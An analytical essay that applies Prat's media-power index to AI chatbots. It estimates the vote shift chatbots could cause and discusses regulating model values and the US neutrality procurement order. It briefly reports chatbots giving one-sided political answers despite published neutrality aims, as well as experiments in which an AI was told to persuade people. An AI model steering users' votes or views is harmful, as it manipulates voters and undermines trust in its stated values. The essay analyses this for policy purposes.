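There is no single share at which a model's values become a public matter. How far AI could move an election depends on how many people ask it for advice, how many then change their vote, and whether the leading models favor the same side. With plausible figures for 2026, if all chatbots favored one candidate, they could shift the margin in a US election by about 0.3 percentage points, enough to decide only very close races.

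### Prat's measure of media power

*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organization's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they wouldn't have made if reporting had been unbiased. Prat's index estimates the most an owner could achieve under the most favorable conditions, and most owners will achieve far less.

The calculation starts from a source's attention share, *a*. Surveys seldom record how long people spend on each source, so *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) assumes that people divide their attention equally among the sources they use.

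Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote with unbiased coverage, but an owner backs candidate A. In the worst case, the owner wins over a fraction *a* of B's voters and leaves B with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can force a tie if that equals one half. B's original lead was 2*s* − 1, so the largest lead the owner can erase is:

power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

Kennedy and Prat give an example in which every source reaches a third of voters.

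| What the source's users follow | Reach | Attention share | Largest lead it can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this source | 33% | 33% | 50 points |
| This source and one other | 33% | 17% | 20 points |
| This source and two others | 33% | 11% | 12.5 points |

An earlier draft of *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) explains the assumptions behind the worst case. The owner cares only about winning the election, not about profit or reputation. Voters don't suspect bias and keep using the source. Each voter also remembers just one news item, picked at random from their sources, so a source that supplies an eighth of someone's news has a one-in-eight chance of deciding their vote.

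The result changes greatly if voters remember a very large number of items. If they also follow no more than two outlets each, an outlet has no power until it reaches half of all voters, and then it has complete power. This is the only version of the theory with a sharp threshold, but its assumptions are too artificial to justify a legal limit at 50%.

Kennedy and Prat also allow for voters who see through bias. If only a fraction *ν* of voters are naive, the formula becomes *νa* / (1 − *νa*). Prat's draft estimates *ν* from a study by DellaVigna and Kaplan, who found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The higher figure implies that about 8.5% of voters are naive, which would give Fox's owner, News Corp, about a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election. But according to Prat, another study of Fox News implies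 that more than 80% of voters are naive. Estimates of how easily voters are misled therefore differ almost tenfold, although researchers can measure attention fairly well.

### What the index implies for AI

Kennedy and Prat applied the index to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country, the leading media organization had an attention share of about 12%. The BBC had 25%, enough to erase a 34-point lead if every British voter were naive. It could move one percentage point of the vote if only about 8% of voters were naive.

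The American results show why reach is a poor measure of power. Facebook reached 52% of respondents and News Corp 46%, but Facebook's attention share was 5.8% and News Corp's was 10.4%. People who got news on Facebook tended to follow more sources, so each source had less influence over them.

The same is probably true of chatbots, because their users follow the news closely. The average person in the 2017 survey used 7.4 news sources. In the table, AI counts as one additional source, and all AI companies count as a single owner.

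| Who uses AI for news | Attention share | Largest lead erased, all voters naive | Largest lead erased, 8.5% naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people, with 7.4 other sources | 1.2% | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% of people, with 7.4 other sources | 6% | 6 points | 0.5 points |
| Everyone, with 7.4 other sources | 12% | 14 points | 1 point |
| Everyone, with one other source | 50% | 100 points | 4.4 points |

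The first row matches current weekly use of chatbots for news across 48 markets. If everyone used AI as one of about eight sources, AI companies together would have about the same attention share as the leading media organization in an average country. Their power would grow much more if people also dropped most of their other sources. A regulator who tracked only the number of AI users would miss that change.

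In these figures, the reader's attention counts toward the chatbot rather than the newspapers it draws on. Kennedy and Prat treat news aggregators the same way, because a company that writes no news can still favor some stories by changing its algorithm. The case for this is stronger with AI, since the company also controls the wording.

### How many votes could chatbots move?

A calculation for one election needs fewer assumptions. Of the 8% of US adults who used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*. They make up 3.2% of adults. Suppose that 5% of them switch from one candidate to the other, all in the same direction:

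0.08 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0016

So 0.16% of adults switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if everyone votes, the margin moves by 0.32 percentage points, or 3,200 votes in a race with a million votes.

The 5% is an assumption, but it is consistent with research on other media. Kennedy and Prat cite a review that found persuasion rates of 6% to 20%. A persuasion rate is measured only among people who could have changed their position. If chatbot users are evenly split between two candidates, half already support the one the chatbot favors, so 3% to 10% of all users would switch at these rates.

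The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 points |
| 15% of adults ask chatbots about the election | 0.60 points |
| 28% of adults ask | 1.12 points |
| 34% or 46% of users want help choosing, the limits of Pew's margin of error | 0.27 or 0.37 points |
| Everyone who asks about the election is open to influence | 0.80 points |
| 1% of those who want help switch | 0.06 points |
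| 10% switch | 0.64 points |
| 24% switch | 1.54 points |
| 3% switch one way and 2% the other | 0.06 points |

The 15% is the share of registered voters who told Caucus AI they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 28% is a high but possible figure for 2030. The 24% comes from the experiments in which 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. Researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them, and people hold firmer views on candidates than on most policies, so 24% is an extreme case.

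Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The number of people who ask might rise three- or fourfold by 2030. The share who switch could be anywhere from 1% to 24%, and if they switch in both directions, most of the effect disappears. More precise surveys of chatbot use would therefore improve the estimate much less than an experiment on how ordinary chatbot answers affect votes.

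The number of people who take voting advice from chatbots could still grow a lot. In a March 2026 Verasight survey, 37% of US adults said they would be very or somewhat comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. If all of them did so and 5% of them switched in one direction, the margin would move by 3.7 points. But only about 3% do so now, and some who are comfortable with the idea may never act on it.

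Turnout matters less. The shift would stay at 0.32 points if people who ask for help voted at the same rate as everyone else, and would be 0.38 points if 60% of them voted, compared with 50% of all adults. Someone who wouldn't otherwise have voted counts half as much as someone who switches candidates, because the other candidate doesn't lose a vote.

The calculation also leaves out AI answers in search. If 40% of adults saw a search summary about a candidate and 0.4% of them switched in one direction, the effect would again be 0.32 points. A switching rate that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment.

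Solving the formula for the share of voters who take AI advice gives a threshold. That share must be *m* / (2*k*) to change a margin by *m* when a net fraction *k* of advised voters switch.

| Margin to overturn | 1% switch | 5% switch | 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 point | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 points | Impossible | 50% | 25% |

The current 3.2% would be enough only in the top right case. The threshold therefore depends on both the AI and how close the race is, and in most races it is far above current use. It may be lower in minor races, because voters there are probably easier to persuade.

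### Why a common lean matters more than one large company

The calculation assumes every chatbot favors the same candidate. If chatbots lean in different directions, the result depends on how many people use each one. Gottfried and colleagues asked US adults which chatbots they use.

| Chatbot | Share of US adults | Share of all reported use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
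| Copilot | 17% | 15% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 12% |
| Grok | 8% | 7% |
| Claude | 6% | 5% |

The first column adds up to 113%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has tried at least two of these six. The second column divides each figure by 113. This gives an occasional user the same weight as a daily one, so it probably understates ChatGPT's share if people mainly use ChatGPT and use the others only occasionally.

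Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and these six chatbots score about 2,400. Kennedy and Prat cite American thresholds of 1,500 for a moderately concentrated industry and 2,500 for a highly concentrated one. They calculated a similar index from attention shares for American news as a whole and got only 317. Someone who moves from news outlets to chatbots has far fewer companies to choose from.

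If people who want help with their vote use the six chatbots in these proportions, the 0.32-point shift changes as follows.

| How the chatbots lean | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| All six favor the same candidate | 0.32 points |
| Grok favors one candidate and the other five favor the opponent | 0.27 points |
| Only ChatGPT leans | 0.12 points |
| ChatGPT favors one candidate and the other five favor the opponent | 0.07 points, against ChatGPT's candidate |
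| Each leans one way or the other at random | Typically 0.16 points |

The last row uses the square root of the concentration index, which gives the typical size of the net lean when the companies' leans are independent. Replacing ChatGPT's lead with six equally popular chatbots would reduce the typical shift only from 0.16 points to 0.13, while a lean common to all six would double the 0.16. Most tests find a shared lean to the left, with Grok as a possible exception.

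Prat's index can account for owners who share a lean by treating them as one owner. He chose not to do this because deciding which owners are like-minded is difficult and subjective. Similarity is easier to judge among chatbots because researchers can ask every model the same question and compare the answers. Regulators could then calculate attention shares for groups of similar models as well as for companies.

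If half of all users get a misleading answer that favors one candidate and half get one that favors the other, the effects may cancel out in the vote total, giving the same result as accurate answers even though everyone has been misled. A rule meant only to protect election results would allow this, but one meant to keep the public well informed would not.

### Four views of where the line is

Some people think models' values are already a public matter because AI answers now appear in search whether or not people choose them. This view is convincing only if people rely on what they see, and the evidence for that is weak. The best argument for it is that a search company can change what most of the public sees without anyone deciding to trust it. The newsletter anchorchange comes close to this view, arguing that figures for deliberate use miss a bigger story about passive exposure and noting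 that AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion users. Simon's argument that AI is already a gateway to information also supports it.

Others think the threshold is still far off, a view that fits Simon and Altay's warning against panic over AI in elections. Haner found that hardly any Americans prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news, and the election calculation gives a shift of about a point even under generous assumptions. Regulating now could also mean writing detailed rules for products that will soon look different. The main objection to this view is that dominance over opinion is hard to reverse, which is also the reasoning behind Germany's limit on audience share. Its strength depends on whether people would return to other sources after a problem came to light, and whether those sources would still exist.

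A third view is that no single share can work as a threshold. Ofcom took this position on news in general when it advised against an absolute limit on market share. The case for different thresholds is even stronger when health is included, because a single wrong answer about a dose can injure someone. Safety standards for health answers should therefore apply whatever the size of a model's audience.

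Elections also need more than one threshold. Thania Sanchez of the States United Democracy Center argues that information about voting should come from the officials who run elections. A registration deadline has one correct answer, so a chatbot that gets it wrong does harm however few people use it. Advice on whom to vote for has no official answer, and its effect on the result depends on how many people receive similar advice. Neither Ofcom nor Sanchez proposes specific thresholds for AI, but their reasoning supports separate rules for facts about voting and advice on whom to vote for.

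Prat's own proposal, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would use a threshold only to start an inquiry. If merging media companies had a combined attention share above it, their merger would be reviewed for its effect on democracy. Regulators could adapt this to AI by starting a review when a group of similar models passes a set share, even without a merger, so that they don't treat the share alone as proof of harm.

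The fourth view is that public control of model values is itself the danger. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the US Constitution should generally protect AI output, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use AI for their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ when a company leaves decisions about content to AI, so it is unclear how far this reasoning covers chatbots.

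Prat's work on media capture, in which politicians and media owners cooperate to mislead the public, also supports this view. In his model, a politician who wants to suppress a story must compensate every outlet for dropping it, so silencing the media costs less when there are fewer outlets. A government could put pressure on six chatbot companies more easily than on hundreds of newspapers. But the model is also an argument against leaving the market concentrated, since a few companies could make such a bargain privately.

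The free-speech argument is strongest against rules that prescribe a model's political answers. It is much weaker against requirements to publish a model's intended values or let researchers test its answers, because neither restricts what the model may say. These requirements would also help settle the disagreement between the first two views by showing whether widely used models share a political lean.

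### What developers have published

Some companies already publish the values they intend their models to have. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behavior, and it includes a few firm rules for high-stakes cases. On contested political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic also notes that a model that nudges many people towards its views could affect society more than one person doing the same.

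OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, tells the company's models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. It counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering.

These documents let outsiders compare a model's answers with a written standard, but they don't guarantee that the model meets it, and the companies can rewrite them whenever they like. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of chatbot answers on about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning ones. The results depend on which topics the newspaper chose and how it classified the answers, but they suggest a gap between the published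 aims and the models' behavior.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

The US government has tried to influence model values through its purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the transparency part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its model's specification, which gives developers a reason to publish their values.

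The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public. It could still affect them, because a company may find it cheaper to sell the government and the public the same model than to train two.

Officials have since begun writing the order into procurement rules. 商傳媒 reported in August 2026 that the White House budget office had turned the principles into guidance and that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, was drafting contract terms. The draft would require suppliers to show that their systems complied and to submit to government testing, and those that failed could lose their contracts. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies, objected that the standards were vague and that language models can't be perfectly accurate. It asked the GSA to require only commercially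 reasonable efforts.

The GSA issued its AI clause about two months later. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Later in October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on carrying out the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Supporters of the order can argue that a government, like any buyer, should be free to refuse a product with a political slant. But the officials who judge neutrality work for an elected president with political views of his own. 商傳媒 reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and for a time told agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat.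 The dispute was about military use, not political answers, but it shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer. Independent testing with public questions and methods would make it harder for any administration to treat agreement with its own views as neutrality.
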